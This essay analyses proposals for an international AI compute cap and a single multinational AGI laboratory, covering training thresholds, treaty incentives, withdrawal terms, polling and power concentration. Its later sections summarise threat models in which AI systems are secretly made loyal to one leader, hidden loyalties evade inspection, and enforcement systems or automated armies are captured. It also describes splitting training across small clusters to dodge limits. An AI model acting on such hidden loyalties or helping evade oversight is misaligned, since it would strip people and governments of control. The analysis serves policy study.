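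Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that progress has sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who work at the testing organisation METR (formerly ARC Evals), examined the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Since February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025.

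Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so dividing h by seven would be a mistake. A forum user, gw (2026), offers a fairly mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI had failed to scale up its training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power at once. If that is right, the pace may not last. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, partly through AI's own work.

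A cap might slow the algorithmic progress that undermines it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presents evidence, partly extrapolated, that two changes could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. One was the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Both help large training runs more than small ones. If developers could do only small runs, they would gain less from such changes, and the cap could come down more slowly than the formula requires.

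Researchers working under a cap would still make discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 improvements that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. Half of them could have been developed on hardware no more powerful than eight H100s. Legal research would therefore keep producing methods that help a little at small scale and possibly a lot at large scale, so the reward for breaking the ban would grow every year.

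For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict training and also research on more efficient general-purpose AI. They believe that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which would make interviews and whistleblower schemes workable. They admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. The 2023 draft treaty defines "algorithmic improvement" in its first article, but no later article restricts it.

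The lower threshold would also have to fall. At a gain of only 3 times a year, the danger threshold would by now be about 3.7 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 reaches in 26 hours. MIRI's *Summary* of its agreement rates an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a home computer might reach the threshold in three to eleven days. No government could regulate training at that level without monitoring private computers. Chips also improve, which adds to the difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either start with a large share of the world's computing power or keep expanding.

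A yearly conference would struggle to keep up with this. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, the cap would be sixty times too high by the next meeting. Scholefield and colleagues mention a proposal by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months, a pace that suits an expert agency better than a meeting of states.

If members had adopted the cap in 2023 and never lowered it, even a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would now let a developer use 10^24 FLOP to match a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP then, slightly more than GPT-4 is estimated to have used. The treaty would now allow any developer with a regulator's approval to build the kind of system it was written to prevent.

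Without a cap, training runs have grown much larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a growth rate of 4.1 times a year in the training compute of notable models. If the largest runs had grown at that rate since GPT-4's release, they would now use around 4 × 10^27 FLOP, some four thousand times the cap. The true figure may be lower, given OpenAI's two slow years, and companies seldom publish it. Either way, a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2026 would require developers to give up several years of products, whereas in 2023 they would mainly have given up GPT-4 and its closest rivals.

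### What a training cap misses

Companies now train their leading models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. Lorica notes that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

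A cap on total training compute would cover both stages of training, including reinforcement learning. But inspectors would find reinforcement learning harder to recognise, because the chips spend much of their time running the model, just as they do when it serves customers. A developer can also start from a model that somebody else has trained. MIRI would ban this later stage of training above a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP, which a thousand H100s would reach in about three days.

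Many recent models also do better if they reason at length before answering. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so with another 10^24 operations the 100-billion-parameter model could generate about 5 trillion tokens of reasoning. The 2023 draft puts no limit on this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability and attributed it to these reasoning models.

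Anthony Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, from Keep the Future Human, proposes limits on how fast a model may run and on its total compute. The speed limit would start at 10^20 operations a second, about what 100,000 H100s can do at full speed, and the total at 10^27 FLOP. Security features in the chips would help enforce both. The limits are generous and meant to prevent superintelligence, and Aguirre accepts that they would probably not stop a dangerous AGI. Barnett suggests that running a model with a dangerous amount of compute may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch, which would somewhat reduce the concern about smaller operators.

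Developers could also hide a large run by spreading it over many small sites. Sixty-three clusters of 16 H100s, about a thousand chips in total, would each be legal under MIRI's limit. Together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month if they lost no time exchanging data, but they would lose some, perhaps a lot, because links between distant sites are much slower than links inside a data centre. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering their maximum size, or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that competent developers might evade the providers' checks.

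Models that anyone can download are the hardest case. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both are above the cap, and people around the world have copies. According to Barnett, the top open models are around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few.

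MIRI's agreement lets people keep using existing models, unlike the 2023 draft, which bans possession. Barnett justifies this by saying that these models are not yet catastrophically dangerous. If a developer published a model that was catastrophically dangerous, a cap on training would come too late, and governments would have to monitor even small clusters.

### Measuring the result instead

Some of the difficulty would disappear if governments could limit how capable a trained model is instead of the compute used to train it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, another way of expressing loss, and use it in shared safety standards. A limit on perplexity would not need a formula for algorithmic progress, because a better training method improves perplexity however little compute it uses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI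 Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute alone for much the same reason.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, is less sure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he welcomes shared measures but points out that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

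A treaty limit on perplexity would also be hard to check. The score depends on the test text, and OpenAI tested on its own private code, so no rival can repeat the measurement. Inspectors can count chips without seeing a model, but to measure perplexity they would need access to the model and a test text that its developer had never seen.

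## Why states would join, stay out or leave

A limit on AI binds only the governments that accept it. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore offer states several reasons to join MAGIC, and Miotti proposes penalties for those that refuse.

### Inducements and penalties

Most of what the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) offers should appeal to countries with no leading AI company. A few American firms now make the important decisions about AI, and a developing country has little hope of restraining them on its own, even though AI accidents might hurt it most. As a member of MAGIC, it would have some say in what gets built.

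Members would also share MAGIC's scientific results. Hausenloy and colleagues hope for early breakthroughs like AlphaFold, perhaps even a cure for cancer. They point out that giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing, so every member could have it. But such easy sharing also weakens the incentive to join, because a discovery that a hundred governments hold will soon reach the rest, and MAGIC would find it hard to refuse a cancer cure to patients whose government had not joined.

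Members would profit later, if MAGIC managed to build controllable general-purpose systems that could do much of today's paid work. They would divide the gains equitably, though the proposal has no formula for this. It cites TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a precedent and says the agreement gave poorer countries access to medicines. TRIPS is a bad precedent because it required countries to grant patents on drugs, and developing countries had to campaign for years before the Doha Declaration of 2001 confirmed that they could override those patents to protect public health. If anything, TRIPS suggests that the countries with the technology will write the rules for sharing it.

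The last benefit is safety. Hausenloy and colleagues think safety and economic gains would persuade states to join even if their scientists were never admitted to the most advanced research.

MAGIC's export controls on chips would apply to states that stayed out and to members that broke the rules. Miotti also proposes sanctions, and would share MAGIC's technical expertise only with members. Governments would also take "typical diplomatic measures" to stop outsiders from building AI smarter than people. Miotti does not explain what governments should do if diplomacy failed.

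The threat of losing access to chips would worry a country that buys them freely from American companies. It would put less pressure on China, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since 2022. To induce China to join, the United States would have to offer to lift those restrictions.

### A treaty within twelve months

Miotti's timetable was very short. The United States or Britain would start by banning training runs above a set size, by executive order if necessary, and would build the emergency system for halting dangerous AI. That country would then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit, six months after the one at Bletchley Park. After twelve months, in November 2024, most of the major AI powers would have signed.

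The MAGIC paper leaves political feasibility aside. Miotti gives dates for a treaty but little argument that governments would meet them. Governments did hold a second summit on time, in Seoul in May 2024, but they had no such treaty to sign.

The order of the steps is a serious problem, because the first country would have to stop its own companies before any rival had promised anything. For the United States, this would mean giving up several months of its lead in the hope that China would follow. Britain had less to lose, but a British ban might achieve little, since Google DeepMind could keep its researchers in London and train its models in American data centres.

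The draft treaty would come into force once any two states ratified it, so the United States and Britain could bind themselves while China carried on without a cap. A government could reduce this risk by passing a cap that takes effect only when named rivals adopt one too.

### When joining pays

An invented example shows why some states would find the offer much more attractive than others. Suppose that a government compares MAGIC with an unrestricted race. It should join if

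sB + ΔqL > pV.

On the left, B is the total benefit from MAGIC and s is the state's share of it. Δq is how much the treaty lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe, and L is the state's loss if one occurs. On the right, p is the state's chance of winning the race alone and V is the value of winning.

If the total benefits of MAGIC (B) and the value of winning the race (V) are both 100, and each state receives 5% of the benefits, a laggard with a 5% chance of winning would expect 5 from either option. Any reduction in risk would then be enough to make it join. A leader with a 50% chance would expect 50 from the race but only 5 from MAGIC, so it would need a reduction in risk worth more than 45.

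Whether the treaty is worth giving up 45 depends on how bad the leader thinks a catastrophe would be. If the loss would be 1,000, ten times the value of the prize, the treaty has to lower the probability of catastrophe by more than 4.5 percentage points to be worth joining. If the loss would be only 100, the treaty has to lower it by more than 45 points, which is hopeless. Somebody who expects uncontrolled AI to kill everyone will think the treaty is clearly worthwhile for the United States, while an official who expects only a few bad cyberattacks will think it absurd, even if they agree on every other number.

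Part of the leader's reluctance comes from the equal shares. Suppose the leader faces ten laggards, each with a 5% chance. If the leader received 50 and each laggard 5, everybody would join for any reduction in risk. But few people would call that division fair, and the leader would have to trust the others to keep paying after it had closed its own projects and lost most of its bargaining power.

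Overconfidence makes a deal harder still. If two rivals each believe they have a 60% chance of winning, together they expect 120 from a prize of 100. No division of the benefits can satisfy both, so lower risk would have to make up the difference. MAGIC might also produce much less than 100. If its scientists never proved a system safe, B would be close to zero, and even the laggard would need a reduction in risk worth more than 5.

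### Free riders

A government choosing between a treaty and a race has a third option if other states have already agreed to stop. It can stay out of the treaty and continue developing AI. It would still enjoy most of the added safety, and its chance of winning would rise because its strongest competitors had left the race.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the treaty's total reduction in risk is worth 20 to the laggard, and that a tenth of this, or 2, depends on its own membership. Its chance of winning has risen from 5% to 30%. Joining is worth 5 + 2 = 7, and staying out is worth 30. If chip controls pushed its chance of winning back down to 5%, staying out would be worth only 5, and the laggard would do better to join.

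No court can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty lasts only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. In "Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements" (1994), the economist Scott Barrett found that treaties that meet this condition can attract many members when cooperation would bring them little, but often attract only a few when it would bring them a great deal.

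In a simplified example with twenty identical states, a state that gives up a dangerous activity loses 10, and each of the twenty, itself included, gains 4. If all of them gave it up, each would be 70 better off, but a stable treaty has only three members. Each member gains 12 and loses 10. If one left, the other two would gain only 8 each by staying, less than the 10 they lose, so they would resume the activity and the leaver would lose its net gain of 2. With four members, one could leave and the remaining three would still find the treaty worthwhile, so the leaver would gain 12 without giving up the activity. If each state instead gained only 0.6 whenever a state gave up the activity, the stable treaty would grow to seventeen members, but even full cooperation would leave each state only 2 better off.

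Because states differ so much in AI capability, a treaty with only three members could cover most of the dangerous development if two of them were the United States and China. But a single uncontrolled system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, in which case restraint by some states would achieve little until every capable state joined. Free riding would then be less attractive, because a state that stayed out to build AGI would endanger itself too. Each government might be willing to stop if it could be sure the others had stopped, so inspection matters as much as any inducement.

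### The Montreal Protocol

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the 1987 Montreal Protocol as evidence that states can give up a dangerous technology together. Its members agreed to phase out CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Almost every state has ratified it, and Finke reports in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that none has withdrawn.

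The Montreal Protocol dealt with free riders in a way that MAGIC could copy. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members and later stopped selling to them. They also restricted imports of non-members' refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. Barrett later credited much of the treaty's success to these trade measures. The protocol could take effect only after eleven states with at least two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so no state had to take on its obligations alone. From 1990 a fund also helped poorer members pay to phase out CFCs. The draft AI treaty requires only two ratifications, and a higher threshold like the protocol's would have been better.

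But giving up CFCs cost fairly little. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell the replacements, and an American government study found that the United States would gain far more than it paid even if it acted alone. In the terms of the worked example, the leader's reduction in risk was worth a great deal and its prize for staying out was small, since no country expected to gain power over the others by continuing to make CFCs. A government that thinks AGI would give it lasting military superiority will accept very heavy trade penalties to stay out.

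The MAGIC paper describes a switch from CFCs to safer chemicals called HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. States that gave up CFCs could still run refrigerators on HFCs. Joining MAGIC would be a much larger sacrifice, because it would ban the most advanced AI before anyone had invented a safe replacement.

### How a limit could end

Governments should find it easier to accept a limit if they know how it could end and how they could leave. Hausenloy and colleagues provide no procedure for leaving MAGIC. In a July 2026 workshop paper, Finke examines both questions for an agreement between China and NATO members to cap training compute. Finke assumes that signatories cannot switch off each other's AI, so a signatory that breaks the agreement mainly risks its reputation.

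Finke looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None defines a measure of success that would end the treaty. They mostly deal with members that want to leave early. Several of the arms treaties let a member withdraw if it judges that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but many other members still do not accept its withdrawal as valid.

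An AI treaty would also need a way to relax its limits once development became safer. Finke considers seven possibilities.

| Basis for relaxing the limit or leaving | Attraction | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Nobody can dispute whether members have met it | Members have very little freedom to leave |
| A fixed term | Simple, with many precedents | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it expires |
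| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Members keep their freedom | Others may reject the reasons given |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | Follows the actual risk most closely | Experts and governments may disagree about what is enough |
| Conditions that members agree later | Members can learn from the first years of the limit | The hardest negotiation is still to come |
| An absence of AI incidents | Fairly easy to check | Somebody could stage an incident, and a quiet period says little about stronger systems |
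| A working global AI project | Removes the race between companies | Requires exceptional cooperation |

The final row describes a project much like MAGIC, except that it would be a reason to relax an existing ban. Finke warns that if the treaty named a particular state as an essential partner, that state could keep the ban in force by refusing to take part.

Finke recommends combining a five-year limit with a new organisation that would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing it. If members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed governments to research on the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Because AI moves so much faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and settle only the conditions for relaxing them later. A government that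 no longer wanted the treaty could end the limit by rejecting every proposed condition and then refusing an extension. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could decide instead, though states outside that group might then not sign.

Members could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which a state outside the treaty, previously far behind, buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be free of the limit before that state catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members could lose their lead if the notice period were longer. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in an earlier study of 86 agreements.

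The same four-month notice period would give the remaining members little time to respond if one member left to race. That member would already have data centres, and could prepare its data and code during the notice period. With 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% of full speed, it could pass 10^24 FLOP about seven hours after its notice expired, and match the estimated size of GPT-4's training run in six days. On receiving its notice, the others would have to assume that it planned to race, and would probably give notice themselves.

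Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could realistically develop frontier AI, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. That treaty is a doubtful model because Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934, the limits lapsed at the end of 1936, and the Japanese navy then built the largest battleships in history.

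### What voters were asked

Miotti claims that MAGIC and the cap have strong public support, citing two YouGov polls from 2023. ControlAI paid for the British poll, which was conducted in October. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 78% of voters supported a global watchdog for AI, 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI, and 57% wanted to slow the growth of AI's abilities.

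Miotti also writes that 74% thought the government should prevent AI from reaching superhuman capabilities. In ControlAI's own summary, 74% wanted to prevent AI from reaching them *rapidly*, while 60% wanted to prevent it altogether. The 60% figure is the relevant one for a ban, and it is still an impressive majority.

The American poll has a similar problem. Miotti reports that 82% of the 1,001 voters surveyed in July for a new think tank preferred to slow AI down, but AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* gives 72%. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) shows that the two figures come from different questions. The 82% is the share who agreed, after reading brief arguments, that "we should go slowly and deliberately", which even an AI company might endorse. The 72% comes from a plainer question about slowing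 development and deployment.

Support fell when the proposal became more specific. In another AI Policy Institute polling question listed by AI Impacts, 49% supported a legally enforced pause in advanced AI research and 25% opposed it. This is probably the closest American result to a vote on the moratorium. AI Impacts describes the institute as an advocacy organisation that favours caution. When a different pollster, Public First, offered the current pace as an option, 39% chose it and 33% wanted to slow down.

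Neither ControlAI's summary nor the institute's release reports asking people whether one international body should have the sole right to build advanced AI, whether they would give up a product they already used, or whether their country should stop if China did not. A government that joined MAGIC would have to defend those choices. It would also be acting on an issue that fewer than 1% of Americans named as the country's most important problem.

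The evaluators' consortium could claim support in more countries. The *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, by the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, covered more than a thousand adults in each of nine countries in October 2023. The share who agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI ranged from 59% in Japan to 76% in Britain and Singapore. The survey did not cover China, though only the American government matters more to either plan than China's.

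### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments now discuss advanced AI directly, but neither has offered to stop building it. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

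Trump and Xi remained far apart on limits to AI. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes Trump as intending to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main safeguard. Xi called for AI to remain under human control. China has also wanted an international body of its own design. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation where countries would coordinate rules and share technology, but which would have no monopoly on development.

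The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI. In the same interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened controls on chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

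Observers disagreed about how much the meeting between Trump and Xi had achieved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish basic safeguards, although they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the military promise would work. The columnist Gideon Rachman concluded in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026) that the leaders had agreed on nothing significant.

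The worked example explains this pattern. An incident channel or a promise about military decisions lowers the risk a little and hardly affects either country's chance of winning, so both can accept it. A cap would take away the United States' advantage in chips. Bessent thinks that China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind", and a government that believes this will set its p well above one half. If p were 80% and the other numbers stayed the same, that government would need a reduction in risk worth more than 75 to accept a cap.

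China ought to find a cap more attractive, since it would cancel much of that American advantage. But Chinese leaders may rate their chances higher than Bessent does. Finke cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average. Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the United States would really stop.

American companies might object less than their government. Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in early 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments on slowing down that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September.

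### Whether middle powers could go first

If neither leader will act, middle powers such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea might. In 2023 Miotti wanted Britain to adopt the cap of 10^24 FLOP and then build a transatlantic alliance to support it. Like the laggard in the example, these countries have little chance of winning the race, so they would give up little by accepting a ban. For the same reason, a ban among themselves would stop very little dangerous work.

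Much of the recent writing on middle powers focuses on their independence rather than on slowing the AI race. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can keep a real choice of technology. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, sets out four scenarios for them, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) calls for Britain to help organise their cooperation. Countries that pooled their money and chips could become more independent without slowing the race.

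To slow the leaders, middle powers would have to withhold something the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. Together, these countries could direct MAGIC's threat at the leaders by refusing to supply any country that would not accept a cap.

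Trying this against the United States would be risky for any government. ASML's machines contain American parts, and the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all rely on American military protection. Rachman thinks smaller countries are already dangerously dependent, and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. Their leaders have so far preferred to make appeals. In September 2026, several world leaders called at the UN General Assembly for a more careful pace and more coordination. In *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed these calls but wanted practical solutions to follow.

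Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. A frightening accident would presumably make governments value reducing the risk much more, which might change even the leader's calculation. Waiting for one is a grim prospect, especially if the first serious accident could leave no chance to act afterwards. Middle powers could at least have a treaty text and a negotiating forum ready. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985, two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole.

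## Control of a single developer, and the loss of competition

Even with a treaty text, a government would still have to settle who runs the laboratory. Hausenloy and colleagues promise "inclusive oversight" of advanced AI and want MAGIC to commit early to letting every nation take part. But they propose no voting rule, no court to hear complaints and no way to remove the people in charge. Several of MAGIC's most important decisions depend on these details, although a first outline can leave them for later.

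### Decisions without a decision-maker

One such decision is when MAGIC may build more powerful systems. It would move from scientific tools to general-purpose AI once its systems were "deemed to be sufficiently safe", but it is unclear who would decide this. MAGIC's scientists would know the most, but they would be judging their own work, and approval would bring them a bigger budget and more interesting research. The draft treaty is similarly unclear about who may lift the cap.

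The voting rule could easily decide the outcome. With one vote per member, a majority of small states could approve a system that the United States and China both thought unsafe. If votes were weighted by contribution, a few rich states could approve it over everyone else's objections. Requiring unanimity to approve a new system would let any member block it, which suits a cautious project, but requiring unanimity to halt a training run would let any member keep a dangerous one going. A sensible charter would therefore require many more votes to start a run than to stop it.

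Someone would also have to decide who receives the finished systems. Hausenloy and colleagues expect member states to use them and share the gains. That works for a program that predicts protein shapes, but a general-purpose system that is very good at finding flaws in software is also a weapon. If MAGIC gave it to a hundred governments, some would probably use it against each other. Keeping it would make MAGIC the only holder of that weapon.

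The MAGIC paper does not forbid a member from using such a system against a rival state or its own political opposition. It also does not forbid MAGIC from using one to find and disable an illegal laboratory abroad. MAGIC would be tempted to do this, because the ban needs enforcing and MAGIC would own the best tools for enforcing it. Without rules, the host country would strongly influence all of these decisions, since its police would guard the site and its power stations would supply the electricity.

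### A prize worth capturing

Concentrated power does not always end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks anyone who predicts one to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. In MAGIC's case, the explanation starts with governments banning every rival, which would give MAGIC the strongest AI in the world by law. Secrecy would keep nearly everyone from seeing what it could do. If the research succeeded, MAGIC's systems could plan, hack and design weapons better than any human staff, and whoever controlled MAGIC would have abilities that nobody else could lawfully develop. A state or faction that wanted power would therefore have a strong reason to capture it, and no other developer would be strong enough to expose or resist the takeover afterwards.

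*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the term "snap coup" for the extreme case, in which whoever controls a superintelligent system can overturn any political or military authority. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes the danger as a lasting and severe loss of power for most people in the world. Even a small yearly risk of this adds up if the monopoly is meant to last. For illustration, a 1% chance of capture each year would amount to about a 40% chance over fifty years.

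*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, examines how someone might use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, but AI that replaced them could be built to obey one person. A leader could demand this openly. The head of an AI project could also do it in secret, by ordering the project's AI systems to make the next generation loyal to him while it appeared to serve everyone. Each generation could pass this loyalty on to the next, until armies and ministries were using systems secretly loyal to him. A small group could also keep the best systems for itself and use them for hacking, weapons research or political strategy.

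*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that cyberattacks on an automated army would be especially attractive, because the attacker could seize the weapons as well as disable them. The attacker might not need to seize all of them. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, as long as the rest of the army stayed out.

Forethought thinks a single centralised project would make all this more likely. Outside inspectors would know much less than the project about how to hide a loyalty, and any AI systems the project used to inspect itself might share that loyalty. If several developers had systems of similar ability, each could use its own to watch the others'.

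MAGIC's security rules would make the problem worse. Each group of scientists would know only its own part of the work, so perhaps only the leadership would know all of it. The threat of prison for revealing classified information would deter not only spies but also employees who wanted to warn member governments about the director.

Much of this is conjecture. Forethought assumes AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and several of its scenarios also require armies that have automated much of the fighting. It acknowledged that researchers had so far trained models to deceive only in basic, easily discovered ways. If MAGIC spent its first ten years trying to build a safe equivalent of GPT-4, its models would be of little use in a coup. The danger would grow as MAGIC built more capable models, so governments might join while it looked harmless and discover the problem when it was much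 harder to leave.

The system for enforcing the ban would be worth capturing from the first day, even if MAGIC's own models were weak. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), which is about economies of many interacting AI agents, warns that powerful people, or the AI itself, could capture central enforcement systems and then disable them or use them as weapons. MAGIC's members would keep a directory of the world's AI chips and could cut off a country's supply. A faction that controlled those powers could enforce the ban selectively, closing its enemies' data centres while leaving its friends' alone.

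### Buterin's essay and polls

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, raised this objection six weeks after the MAGIC paper appeared. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) was a reply to the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto in praise of technology. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks AI might kill everyone. He names MAGIC as an early version of a plan that leads to a minimal world government for AI. He argues that if such a consortium created superintelligent AI, it would have a natural path to becoming that government.

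Buterin worries that AI removes an old limit on tyranny. Rulers of large empires could not watch everybody, so opponents could usually find somewhere to regroup. OpenAI was serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

That month, Buterin had asked people online whether they would prefer one group to have a monopoly on highly advanced AI, with a ten-year head start, or everyone to wait ten years. He ran nine polls, asking about three possible monopolists (a corporation, a government and a multinational body) on each of three platforms. A majority preferred the delay in all nine, and in seven of them by at least two to one. Even the multinational body, the option closest to MAGIC, lost on every platform.

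These polls are weak evidence about the public. Buterin admits that each was small, but argues that the uniform results make up for it. Uniform results make a fluke less likely, but they can't correct for a bias that all nine samples shared. The respondents came across Buterin's polls and chose to answer, and a blockchain founder's audience probably dislikes central authority more than most people do.

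Buterin's polls also offered a narrower choice than the one MAGIC presents, because respondents could not choose to let companies carry on as they were. MAGIC would itself involve a long delay, since its scientists would stop whenever they could not prove a system safe. Someone who rejects a monopolist with a ten-year head start might accept one that worked slowly. Still, the polls did at least ask about a monopoly, which the surveys Miotti cites apparently did not, and the results were discouraging.

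Buterin suggested that an outright ban on extremely advanced AI might be more popular than licences for a few developers, particularly if the law also required developers to publish the models that remained legal. Such a ban would keep MAGIC's moratorium without its laboratory.

In a 2024 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin argued that distrust of authority extends well beyond American libertarians, and that governments distrust each other too. Many people might accept their own government taking control of the world's AI, but few would accept a major government picked at random. A consortium partly answers this worry because no single state would own it, but every member would still fear that another might come to dominate it.

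### Power that companies already have

A supporter of MAGIC can reply that a few unelected people already control advanced AI. Hausenloy and colleagues describe a small group of companies that work in private and know far more than governments and the public do. In April 2025 Forethought noted that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Forethought expected the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rose.

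Companies face some checks that MAGIC would not. A government can regulate them or break them up, and an unhappy scientist can leave for a competitor. But these checks depend on no company getting too far ahead, and Buterin doubts that a balance among many AI developers would last. On Ethereum, one piece of software once ran more than 70% of the part of the network that matters for security. The market alone did not fix this, and it took deliberate effort by the community to get the software's share below 45%.

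A balance between AI developers could be harder to maintain, because better AI can speed up the work of improving AI. If two developers' systems improve by the same percentage every month, the ratio between their capabilities never changes. But if a system that is twice as capable improves by twice the percentage, a developer that starts 10% behind falls much further back. When the leader's system is ten times as capable as at the start, it is about twice as capable as its rival's. When it is a hundred times as capable as at the start, it is about twelve times as capable as its rival's.

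If progress went like this, the world might end up with a monopoly whether or not anyone founded MAGIC. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build AGI decides what happens next, including whether to give power back to others. In that scenario, a consortium with a charter would look much better than whichever company happened to win. If progress is steadier and several developers stay close together, MAGIC would create a concentration of power that the world could otherwise avoid. I.J. Good and many others have speculated about which path to AGI is more likely, but nobody has seen either.

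Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively argues against centralising, mainly because it would concentrate power, and stresses how uncertain this conclusion is. Some of its reasoning does not apply to MAGIC. It predicts that a single Western project would lead China to speed up, which would be much less of a problem if China had joined MAGIC. But MAGIC would have no lawful competitor anywhere, whereas a Western project would still have Chinese competitors.

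### What rivals are good for

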